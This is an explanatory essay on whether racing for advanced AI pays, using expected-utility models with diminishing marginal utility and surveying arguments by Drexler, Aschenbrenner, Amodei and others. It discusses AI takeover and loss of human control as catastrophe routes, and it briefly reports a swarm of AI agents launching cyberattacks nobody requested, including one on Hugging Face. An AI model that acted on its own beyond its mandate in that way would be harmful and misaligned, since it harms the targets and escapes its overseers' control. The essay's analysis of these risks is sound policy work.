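# How the Losing Outcomes Shape the Value of Racing for Advanced AI

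## The gamble, its losing outcomes and diminishing marginal utility

An AI race is a competition in which states or companies each try to develop advanced AI before their rivals do. The prize is a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose one's will on everyone else. AI systems already help to build better ones, and if this process ran fast enough, a lead of a few months might become impossible to close. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the recommendation as a sign that Americans now see a race as already under way. They add that China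 does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

What happens to the losers of a race for advanced AI matters at least as much as who wins, although much of the public argument focuses on the winner. This is because wealth has diminishing marginal utility, meaning that extra wealth adds less to a person's well-being the more they already have. A very rich winner is therefore only somewhat better off than a rich partner in a deal, while a loser may be far worse off than either.

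### The choice as a lottery

In decision theory, a lottery is a list of possible outcomes, each with a probability. Racing is a lottery with three possible outcomes. The first is that the racer wins. The second is subordination, in which a rival wins with an AI it controls and the racer lives under the rival's power. The third is a shared catastrophe, in which AI escapes human control or the contest causes a ruinous war, and winner and loser both suffer. The alternative to racing is a settlement, in which rivals hold back and each is promised a share of what AI produces.

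This division follows the dangers that Rendall and colleagues describe: a rival may overtake you, the race may start a war, and everyone may lose control of the technology. They also point out that at most one party can win, so at least one racer should be thinking about the losing outcomes.

Formal models of the race have used much the same outcomes since 2016, when Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the model that most later work builds on. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its payoffs. A safe win is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 to everybody, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity from 0 to 1. At full enmity, losing to the rival is exactly as bad as the disaster. These payoffs therefore cannot represent a rival's win that is worse than disaster, or a disaster that is worse than losing to a total enemy.

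Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that last restriction. In their model a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C, where W is the size of the winner's advantage (0 to 1) and C can be as large as one likes. If s is the chance that a player's own victory would be safe, and s′ the same for the rival, the value of the contest to that player is

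P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C].

A racer's safety is set at 0.85, which means a 15% risk of catastrophe. Suppose two equally capable states both race and the winner gets everything (W = 1). If a catastrophe is as bad as a win is good (C = 1), the formula gives each state a value of 0.275. If it is five times as bad (C = 5), the value falls to −0.325, even though the odds of winning are the same.

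These models take the value of each outcome as an input. Explaining where a figure such as 1 − W might come from requires a rule that converts living standards into well-being.

### Expected utility and its curvature

Utility is a number that stands for how good an outcome is for someone. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For the race it is

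P(win) × u(win) + P(subordination) × u(subordination) + P(catastrophe) × u(catastrophe),

and racing is the better choice when this sum exceeds the expected utility of the settlement.

If utility rose in a straight line with consumption (the goods and services a person uses), this would amount to comparing average wealth, and a coin flip between 100 and nothing would be as good as a certain 50. Hardly anyone who had 50 would take that bet. Economists model this reluctance with concave utility, which keeps rising with consumption but by less with each additional unit.

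The family of curves they use most is CRRA utility, short for constant relative risk aversion:

u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), with u(c) = log c when γ = 1.

Here c is consumption and γ (gamma) is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. At γ = 0 the curve is a straight line. The higher γ is, the faster extra consumption loses value. "Constant" means that a person's attitude to proportional risks doesn't depend on how rich they are. Someone with log utility is indifferent, at every level of wealth, to a coin flip that either doubles or halves their consumption. Someone with γ = 2 would accept a certain loss of 20% of their consumption to avoid the same flip.

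Economists who compare being alive with being dead add a constant, ū, to the formula. Jones (2023) adds it in *The A.I. Dilemma* so that death can count as zero and life as something positive. In a comparison where everybody lives, the constant appears on both sides and cancels, so it isn't needed yet.

The slope of the curve, called marginal utility, is c^(−γ). It gives the value of a little more consumption to someone who already has c, and it grows as consumption falls. With log utility a small extra amount is worth 100 times as much to someone at a consumption of 1 as to someone at 100. With γ = 2 it is worth 10,000 times as much, and a further hundred times more at a consumption of 0.1. (As consumption nears zero the formula sends utility itself towards minus infinity for any γ of 1 or more, which is a serious difficulty when an outcome might kill people.)

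At high levels of consumption, the utility curve flattens. Jones stresses that when γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, however large consumption becomes. At γ = 2, raising consumption from 100 to infinity adds only as much utility as raising it from 50 to 100. Log utility has no upper limit, but it rises slowly.

### What value of γ is reasonable

Much depends on γ, and economists disagree about its value. Governments need a figure to weigh costs and benefits that fall on richer future people. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British finance ministry's guidance, uses 1.0 but cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), an independent report by Freeman and Groom that the Treasury commissioned, puts the likely range for the UK at 1 to 1.5 and recommends 1.25. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 1.5 by default.

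Evidence on how people treat risk is messier. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies and corrected them for publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to favour striking results. The corrected mean was 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. An earlier version of the study, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (2022), warns against using the mean of 1 to justify log utility. In the CRRA formula, a single number, γ, governs both how people treat risk and how willing they are to shift consumption over time, and evidence on shifting consumption points to a γ of about 3.

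None of these figures comes from choices in which consumption might rise fiftyfold or more, so applying them here is an extrapolation. Log utility (γ = 1) may understate how quickly marginal utility falls over increases that large. The engineer and futurist Eric Drexler has long argued that AI-driven abundance weakens the case for fighting over resources. The 2024 essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, which sets out this argument using log utility, acknowledges in a footnote that log utility values going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 exactly as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. Most people would care far more about the first increase. At γ = 2, the first increase is worth a thousand times as much as the second, which may be too large a difference. It is therefore reasonable to use values of 1 and 2 throughout the argument, with 3 as a cautious case.

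### A running example

Suppose that today's consumption is 1, a settlement would give each side 50, and winning the race would give 100. These are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, not forecasts. If we ignore catastrophe for now, how much must the loser still have for racing to be as good as settling?

Call the winner's chance p and the loser's consumption x. Racing matches the settlement when

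p × u(100) + (1 − p) × u(x) = u(50).

With log utility, the solution is x = 50 × 2^(−p/(1−p)). At a 60% chance of winning, the exponent is −1.5, so x is 50/2.83, or about 17.7. With γ = 2, the solution is x = 100(1 − p)/(2 − p), which at 60% is 40/1.4, or about 28.6. The table shows results for four values of γ.

| Risk aversion | 60% chance of winning | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
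| γ = 1 (log utility) | 17.7 | 0.10 | about 10^(−28) |
| γ = 1.5 | 24.1 | 3.8 | 0.06 |
| γ = 2 | 28.6 | 9.1 | 0.99 |
| γ = 3 | 34.3 | 18.0 | 5.8 |

Racing is better than settling only if the loser would have more than the figure shown. A state with a 60% chance of winning and log utility should race only if defeat would still leave its people almost eighteen times richer than they are now. With a 90% chance and γ = 2, they would have to be nine times richer. With a 99% chance and γ = 2, they would have to keep about what they have today. A state with a 99% chance and log utility should race almost regardless of how little defeat would leave its people, as long as it left them something.

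With straight-line utility none of this would matter. Any chance of winning above one half would justify the race, even if losers got nothing.

The pattern arises because victory adds little utility beyond a settlement. With log utility, moving from today's living standard (1) to the settlement (50) adds 3.91, while moving from the settlement to victory (100) adds 0.69. At γ = 2, the gains are 0.98 and 0.01, so a racer who gives up the settlement and falls back to today's living standard loses 98 times what victory would have added, and needs odds of 98 to 1 in favor of winning. If losing means keeping today's living standard, racing is justified only when the chance of winning is at least about 85% with log utility, 95% at γ = 1.5 and 99% at γ = 2.

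A bigger prize helps less than one might expect. With a 90% chance of winning and γ at 2, doubling the prize to 200 lowers the consumption the loser must have from 9.1 to 6.5 times today's level. Even an infinite prize lowers it only to 5 times. A bigger prize helps more under log utility. At a 60% chance of winning, doubling it lowers the loser's required consumption from 17.7 to about 6 times today's level. But for anyone much more risk-averse than log utility implies, whether the gamble is worth taking depends mainly on the losing outcome and very little on the size of the prize.

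If racing also brings a risk of catastrophe that settling would not, the chance of winning or the consumption left to a loser has to be higher than in the table to make up for it.

The arithmetic does not determine what x would be. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk that preceded the essay of the same name, Drexler (2018) imagined two parties who each start with half of all resources, which then expand a thousandfold. If one party takes 90% of the new total, the other is still 200 times richer than before. If resources expand by only 50%, the same split leaves the other party with 70% less than it had. Consumption at 200 times today's level is above every figure in the table, while a tenth of today's level is at or below nearly all of them. A defeated state should expect an outcome that depends on how the victor behaves.

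### What the example leaves out

The example makes two large assumptions. It treats the 50 as certain, but a rival might break its promise, so the settlement is a lottery too. It also assumes that welfare depends only on consumption.

People care about things besides consumption that a race could decide. A population under foreign control might consume twenty times what it does now and still consider itself ruined, because it had lost its freedom or its say over its own future. The 2024 essay concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic" for the case for sharing. If the winner values dominance for its own sake, 100 understates what winning is worth to it, and the gap between 50 and 100 is larger than it appears.

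Length of life is another omission. HM Treasury discounts health benefits at 1.5% a year and most other benefits at 3.5%, reasoning that an extra year of life does not lose value as incomes rise. Jones applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that if it brought medical advances that cut death rates, those gains would not lose value as people became richer. That could make a win much more valuable. It would also make a settlement more valuable if the settlement delivered the same advances, so they favor racing only if racing would bring them sooner or with more certainty.

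### Three views of the gamble

People who accept that extra wealth has diminishing value still disagree about whether to race. Some, including Drexler, think the worst outcomes count against racing, because taking everything adds little to a fair share and the attempt risks losing far more. Others think losing to a rival is itself the ruin to avoid. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which opposes racing, reconstructs their argument as follows: a decisive military disadvantage would be intolerable, so a state must develop advanced AI first to protect itself. A third group considers the losses finite, even when they include death on a large scale, and thinks a big enough gain in wealth or length of life can be worth risking them.

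Part of the dispute is over probabilities, in particular whether one side's restraint would make a shared catastrophe any less likely if the other side carried on. People also disagree about where death, extinction and subjugation belong on a scale of value built for consumption, and whether we can infer this from the sums people pay to avoid small risks of dying. A third disagreement is over how badly the losers would live under a rival's dominance and whether they could ever recover, which also affects the value of waiting to learn more. The remaining disagreements are about which choice has the less bad worst case, given that a promised share may never arrive, and whether rules that work for a long series of bets apply to a race that happens once.

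## The view that the worst outcomes tell against racing

The case for restraint starts from the idea that getting everything is only slightly better than getting a fair share. Drexler gave the best-known version in the 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, describing futures that nearly everyone would strongly prefer to the present. Drexler argued that AI could bring them within reach by making all parties enormously richer.

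### Drexler's argument

In Drexler's example, two equal parties see their total resources grow a thousandfold. Under log utility, a party that keeps its half gains 6.9 units, while one that grabs 90% gains 7.5, or about 9% more. If the total grew by only half, keeping the same share would add 0.41 and grabbing 90% would add 0.99, more than twice as much. People used to slow growth therefore have some reason to see resources as worth fighting over.

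Drexler then argues that "greed brings risk". Trying to take everything provokes a conflict that would not otherwise occur, and the expected losses outweigh the small extra gain. On this view, a party does best to aim for a division that looks reasonably fair to the others. The argument doesn't need the Kelly criterion or any other rule for repeated bets, because Drexler is considering one decision about one huge change.

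Abundance affects the case for racing only when the losing outcome doesn't improve along with the total. Moving from a 50% share to a 90% share adds 0.59 units of log utility however large the total is. If a failed grab left the loser with 10% of the total, the attempt would need a 73% chance of success to break even, whether the total grew by half or a thousandfold. If failure instead left the loser with only what it had before the growth, the attempt would need a 41% chance if the total grew by half and a 92% chance if it grew a thousandfold. The required chance would be higher still if failure meant war or extinction.

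In a 2025 essay, *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler assigns illustrative values to the choice between cooperating and racing. Mutual cooperation is worth 95 to each side. If one side dominates the other, the winner gets 100 and the loser −100. If both race, each faces an unknown chance of either result. On these figures, a bid for dominance has a higher expected value than mutual cooperation only if its chance of success is above 97.5%.

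A state that was certain its rival would cooperate and remain vulnerable could still gain 5 by cheating. The deal therefore needs arrangements that make cheating fail. Drexler proposes defensive weapons on a huge scale and inspection methods that let each side confirm what the other's weapons can and can't do. Drexler thinks states overlook this option because they assume that mutual defence is technically impossible. Since no state willingly accepts subordination either, an arms race looks like the only choice. The essay admits that the gap of 5 counts only material welfare.

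Drexler's picture of the technology also makes sharing easier to imagine. In a companion talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he urged people to rethink how superintelligent AI would emerge and function. He expects a growing range of AI services, each performing tasks in limited time with limited resources. Together, these services can do almost anything, including developing new services. If that is right, abundance doesn't depend on a single all-powerful agent that somebody must build first.

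### Why racing makes the worst outcomes more likely

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing should think the risk very large. They grant, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states know this. For the advantage to be decisive, the owner's military capability would have to leap ahead before others could catch up, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from attacking one another.

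A rival that saw such a project coming would have reason to attack it before it was finished. It might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, and gamble that the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a racer to avoid this danger: its rivals fail to understand what is at stake, the project stays secret, or the rivals believe they can win. They think secrecy is probably impossible at the scale required, and if rivals believe they can win, the race is close and victory is far from certain.

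The same reasoning applies to loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely an AI is to escape human control, but they point out that an AI able to overpower a superpower's military would also threaten the state that built it. Even an AI that stayed under control would give a few people inside the winning state more power than democratic institutions could check. To benefit from winning, a state has to avoid war, loss of control and this concentration of power. If it had, say, an independent 80% chance of avoiding each, its chance of avoiding all three would be about half.

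Drexler argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, another 2025 essay, that a bigger lead could make racing more dangerous. A side that believes it is about to lose may turn to extreme measures, such as a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that destroys data centres without directly killing anyone. A race could also inflame existing disputes. Rendall and colleagues think it would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

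In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. They describe five routes to one: a takeover by AI, misuse by whoever controls it, preventive war, an accumulation of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their makers intend, would by itself remove only the risk of a takeover. Addressing the other dangers requires laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build.

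Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and to help with their work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that this may be true of technical research. But if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. A test that shows a system is dangerous is also of little use to a developer that would lose too much by stopping.

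### Whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage

All this assumes that coming first brings a decisive advantage, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt. Such an advantage may require a long lead, so that a state at "capability level 30" could dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Long leads are hard to keep because rivals can sabotage the leader's data centres or steal its models. AI companies' security falls well short of what would stop a determined state from stealing them. Rapid self-improvement by AI might still create a long lead, but it would also make it harder for anyone to stay in control.

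These doubts weaken the case for racing, because if the winner can't dominate, it gains less and the loser has less to fear. If the advantage would be decisive, supporters of racing still face Katzke and Futerman's argument that rivals would have a strong reason to attack. The two arguments don't cover every case, because states might start a war over an advantage that they wrongly believed to be decisive.

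Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes a related criticism of the "entente" strategy in the 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would gain a lead in powerful AI, use it to secure military superiority, and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. Tegmark argues that nobody is on course to learn how to control such AI in time, so the coalition would lose control of its own AI, just as an authoritarian winner would. Tegmark instead proposes "tool AI", systems built for particular purposes that people can control, with each country imposing safety standards on its own companies out of self-interest. This criticism depends on a high probability of losing control, whereas Katzke and Futerman's argument about war would hold even if that probability were low.

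### What cooperation has to add

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make their case through a series of changes to one state's payoffs. They use the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Only this state races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
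| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. The last row is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back too. Katzke and Futerman also describe the race as a trust dilemma.

Even after the payoffs are adjusted for doubts about a decisive advantage, racing never scores worse than holding back. Both options score 3 if the rival holds back, and if the rival races, racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0. The rise in the value of cooperation from 3 to 5 gives a state a positive reason for restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute the rise to joint safety research, common testing standards and a lower risk of war. They argue that cooperation would also give each state protection from domination by the other, which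 was the main reason to race.

Much therefore depends on whether rivals could reach such an agreement and check that both were keeping it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to cooperation between Cold War rivals, and to the large computing centres that frontier AI still needs, which are relatively easy to monitor. Katzke and Futerman expect inspection to work because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI. That difference seems doubtful when the companies building the most advanced models also sell them to the public. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) compares AI with successful efforts to control nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and judges conditions less favourable for AI on most of eight dimensions. The comparison is qualitative, but it is a reason not to take the last row of the table for granted.

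### The argument in premises

Put together, the case for restraint runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI could make every party to a settlement many times richer than it is today. (Empirical)
2. Once a party is that rich, taking the rest adds little to its well-being. (Value)
3. No racer can be confident of winning, and racing makes war and loss of human control more likely. (Empirical)
4. Defeat, war and loss of control are far worse than a settlement, and a larger prize doesn't make up for them. (Value)
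5. Rivals can reach a settlement and verify it, and one side's restraint makes the other's more likely. (Strategic)
6. Therefore racing is not in any party's interest.

Drexler provides most of the support for the claims about wealth and its diminishing value. Katzke and Futerman focus on the dangers of racing and the prospects for agreement, as do Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Their arguments would still count against racing even if winning were worth much more than a fair share, as long as the dangers were large enough.

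### Who acts on this view in late 2026

The most prominent person to call for a slowdown is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had been a leading advocate of the entente. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he gave two reasons for slowing the whole industry. The first was that AI was increasingly building its own successors, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm with similar faults could do catastrophic damage.

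Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI self-improvement. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The announcement, which StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, gives better security and alignment as the main reasons. It also says that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of such a lead, so the delay could be a real sacrifice.

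Amodei's reasons for slowing match only part of the argument for restraint. Amodei agrees that moving too fast makes a shared catastrophe more likely, and supports coordination with China, but does not rely on the idea that a fair share is nearly as good as everything. Amodei rejects a pause, insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and wants the United States to keep its lead and its export controls. This plan aims for safer development while staying ahead, which is far from a settlement between equals. The November essay also rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "cosmic dice" with fixed odds, since careful developers can make the risks "very small".

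Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that good practice can make the risks very small. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to overwhelm every other source of national strength.

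The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, comes closer to the full argument. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes on the group's behalf that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a deal. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the group would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

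### Which ruin to avoid

That fallback brings out a serious objection. Subordination and shared catastrophe are both ruinous, and an aversion to ruin doesn't tell a state which of them to avoid. Suppose racing lowers the chance of subordination by *a* and raises the chance of catastrophe by *b*. If victory is treated as no better than a settlement, holding back is the better choice only when

*b* × (loss from catastrophe) > *a* × (loss from subordination).

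If racing cuts the chance of subordination by 20 percentage points and adds 5 points to the chance of catastrophe, restraint is better only if catastrophe is more than four times as bad as subordination. Greater risk aversion makes both losses larger, but doesn't by itself determine the ratio between them.

Katzke and Futerman's partial answer is that victory might not prevent subjugation, because the winning state's citizens could still be subjugated by a domestic power instead of a foreign one. But a state that trusted its own institutions would still have reason to prefer its victory to its rival's.

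Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that human extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance, but decline to say whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. Taken at face value, their payoffs favour racing in that case, by 1 to 0. They consider such certainty unrealistic. Writing in 2025, they saw little evidence that China was racing, and warned that an American race could persuade it to start. If restraint makes a rival hold back, it reduces both dangers, and a state need not choose between them. If the rival would race regardless, advocates of restraint have to show that one side's slowing down still makes catastrophe less likely, by enough to justify a greater risk of subordination.

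## The view that losing to a rival is the ruin to avoid

People who favour racing usually start with the situation where the case for restraint is weakest, in which a rival will carry on whatever anyone else does. Holding back then exposes a state to the rival's victory instead of securing it a fair share, so racing becomes a kind of insurance. A state can accept this argument even if it wants no more wealth than a settlement would give it.

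The running example shows how much the starting point matters. A state with γ = 2 that would fall back to today's living standard if it lost needed about a 99% chance of winning before it should give up a settlement worth 50. That assumed a certain settlement. Suppose instead that restraint brings the settlement only with probability q, and otherwise ends in subordination at today's living standard. Leaving catastrophe aside, racing with a chance p of winning is better when

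p × [u(100) − u(1)] > q × [u(50) − u(1)].

With γ = 2 this means p > 0.99q, and with log utility p > 0.85q. A state with a 60% chance of winning should race if it puts the chance of a settlement below about 61% (γ = 2) or 71% (log utility). If no settlement is possible, any chance of winning is enough to justify racing. Diminishing marginal utility now favours whichever option is more likely to keep the state out of its rival's power.

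### Aschenbrenner's case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known early version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be decisive. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. The American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead in superintelligence would defeat even nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces.

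Aschenbrenner thinks defeat would be so terrible because it might be permanent. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who could turn against them. A ruler with superintelligence could use obedient machines instead, and root out dissent with near-perfect lie detection. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are and wants societies to remain able to experiment and correct their mistakes, so his argument doesn't rest on American values being superior.

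He also thinks a treaty would fail. Arms control worked in the 1980s, he argues, because each side kept thousands of warheads, so cheating could gain little. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country could gain everything by breaking the treaty with a secret crash programme. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would then set the terms, which would include a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

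Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know what China's leaders intend and that they might behave responsibly, but his argument requires only a serious chance that they wouldn't.

### Amodei and the democratic coalition

Amodei has made a similar case for several years. In the January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he warned that if China obtained millions of advanced chips, even parity in AI might not last. China could direct more talent and money to military uses, and its industrial base might then help it take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything". A year later he wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", a passage Axios quoted in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and he listed AI companies as the next danger.

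His company, Anthropic, explained the fear more fully in *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. Repression has always depended on people willing to carry it out, and AI could remove that limit. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips, which it thinks could help secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. But it also warns that the word "race" gives a "false impression that there is a finish line". If there is no finish line, a state that falls behind may be able to catch up, so insurance against falling behind is worth less.

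The paper is also more persuasive about repression inside China than about how that repression would reach Americans. Bauschard makes the same complaint about Amodei's later warning of a "grave danger", calling the argument "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. Aschenbrenner answers that AI would greatly speed up military research, but this works only if the lead grows very large.

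Amodei's entente strategy, which Tegmark criticised, relies on a coalition of democracies and is meant to end in a bargain. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes the terms from his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, under which adversaries would "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". As in Aschenbrenner's plan, a strong lead comes first and sharing follows.

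### Washington's claim that China won't stop

American officials and think tanks tend to say less about permanent dictatorship and more about what China will do. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". As Roussel and colleagues recount, the think tank pointed to Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

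The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation used the same reasoning in September 2026 against a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence. ITIF (2026) predicted that China would keep developing the technology, so an American ban would give up the lead "while doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks". President Trump said that month that "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium.

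China is probably not running the same race. In April 2026, Andrew Lohn told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China "appears to be competing in a different AI race". According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, some Chinese companies talk about building artificial general intelligence, but the country's policymakers are pursuing a different approach. Alibaba's $53 billion covers three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

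These figures show that China is spending far less, but not that it would stop if the United States did. Chip controls and limited capital hold Chinese companies back, and Lohn thinks China may want to steal American models and training methods. Aschenbrenner expected China to make an all-out effort only after its leaders understood what AI could do.

### The same fear in China

Chinese critics see the United States as the power seeking domination. After Amodei called in September 2026 for a slowdown that would preserve the American lead, China's commerce ministry described his essay as "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, also reports an objection from Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while advocating restrictions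 meant to slow China down. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports for the state-run *Global Times* that other Chinese experts see little difference between Americans who want to slow AI and those who don't, and believe both camps want to contain China.

The closest Chinese counterpart to Aschenbrenner's argument comes from Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the AI company DeepSeek. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post in which Liu imagines a future where a few technology companies control most resources and everyone else makes do with weak AI. Liu asks readers to guess whether that would happen if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI forever. He thinks slowing his own work would achieve nothing because other companies' models would develop anyway, so he feels he must join "the cruel arms race". Liu's remedy, unlike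 Aschenbrenner's, is to make the best AI open and cheap for everybody.

Chinese officials are milder in their public statements. They complain of hegemony, containment and monopoly, but don't say that China must win to escape subjugation. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered Amodei by warning against "vicious competition" and calling on all parties to work together, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China has an obvious interest in opposing chip controls, and Anthropic, which competes with Chinese companies, has an interest in supporting them.

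Still, Chinese leaders could find the American plans threatening even if they read them correctly. A promise to share the benefits once China can no longer win would leave China dependent on American goodwill, which is very close to what Americans fear from a Chinese victory. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that each country wants to keep the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it.

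### When the insurance is worth its price

Ordinary insurance costs a small, certain sum. A state that insures itself by racing pays with an added chance of a shared catastrophe, so the price may itself be ruinous. To add the gain from victory to the earlier comparison of subordination and catastrophe, measure every outcome from the settlement. Let S be the utility lost in subordination, C the utility lost in a catastrophe and V the utility that victory adds. Racing is better than holding back when

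a × S + v × V > b × C,

where a and b are, as before, the fall in the chance of subordination and the rise in the chance of catastrophe, and v is the rise in the chance of victory. In the running example V is tiny at γ = 2, only 0.01, so the condition is close to a × S > b × C. Racing must reduce the chance of subordination by more than it increases the chance of catastrophe, once each is weighted by how bad it is.

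Suppose a state believes that its rival will race regardless, and assigns these probabilities:

| Outcome | If the state holds back | If the state races |
|---|---|---|
| Victory | 0% | 50% |
| Settlement | 10% | 0% |
| Subordination | 80% | 30% |
| Catastrophe | 10% | 20% |

Racing cuts the chance of subordination by 50 percentage points and raises the chance of catastrophe by 10 points, so it is worthwhile if catastrophe is less than about five times as bad as subordination.

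Now suppose that subordination would leave people with today's living standard. With log utility, racing is better only if a catastrophe would leave survivors with at least five billionths of that standard. The threshold rises to 0.20 at γ = 2 and 0.45 at γ = 3. Greater risk aversion puts more weight on the worse of the two losses, which here is catastrophe, so it makes racing harder to justify. If subordination were the worse loss, greater risk aversion would favour racing.

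### Three reasons to think the price is low

One way to satisfy the condition is to hold that living under the rival would be at least as bad as dying, as in the Cold War slogan "better dead than red". Racing is then justified whenever it reduces the risk of subordination by more than it raises the risk of catastrophe, even if it raises that risk a lot. Aschenbrenner comes close to this position when he writes that by failing to win "we risk it all". But he also fears that the race will end in self-destruction, and he doesn't say which outcome would be worse. Whether subordination would be as bad as death depends on how the losers would live and whether they could ever recover. Racing would also expose people in other countries to the risk of catastrophe, though they might care much less which power won.

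ITIF and the American Enterprise Institute rely on the more modest claim that losing would be bad and that racing adds little danger because the rival will build the technology anyway. The model by Roussel and colleagues shows that this argument depends on whether a state that pauses can still win. In the model, a racer that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose the winner takes everything, the two states are equally capable and the rival races. If pausing means certain defeat, the risk of catastrophe is 15% either way, and racing is better however terrible a catastrophe would be. But if a pausing state would still have a 25% chance of winning safely, it should pause once a catastrophe is more than about 4.7 times as bad as victory is good.

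That calculation keeps the risk at 15% whether one state races or two. Aschenbrenner himself thinks a close race is much more dangerous than a comfortable lead, since neither side would dare to slow down. If he is right, joining the race can raise the danger even when the rival would have raced alone.

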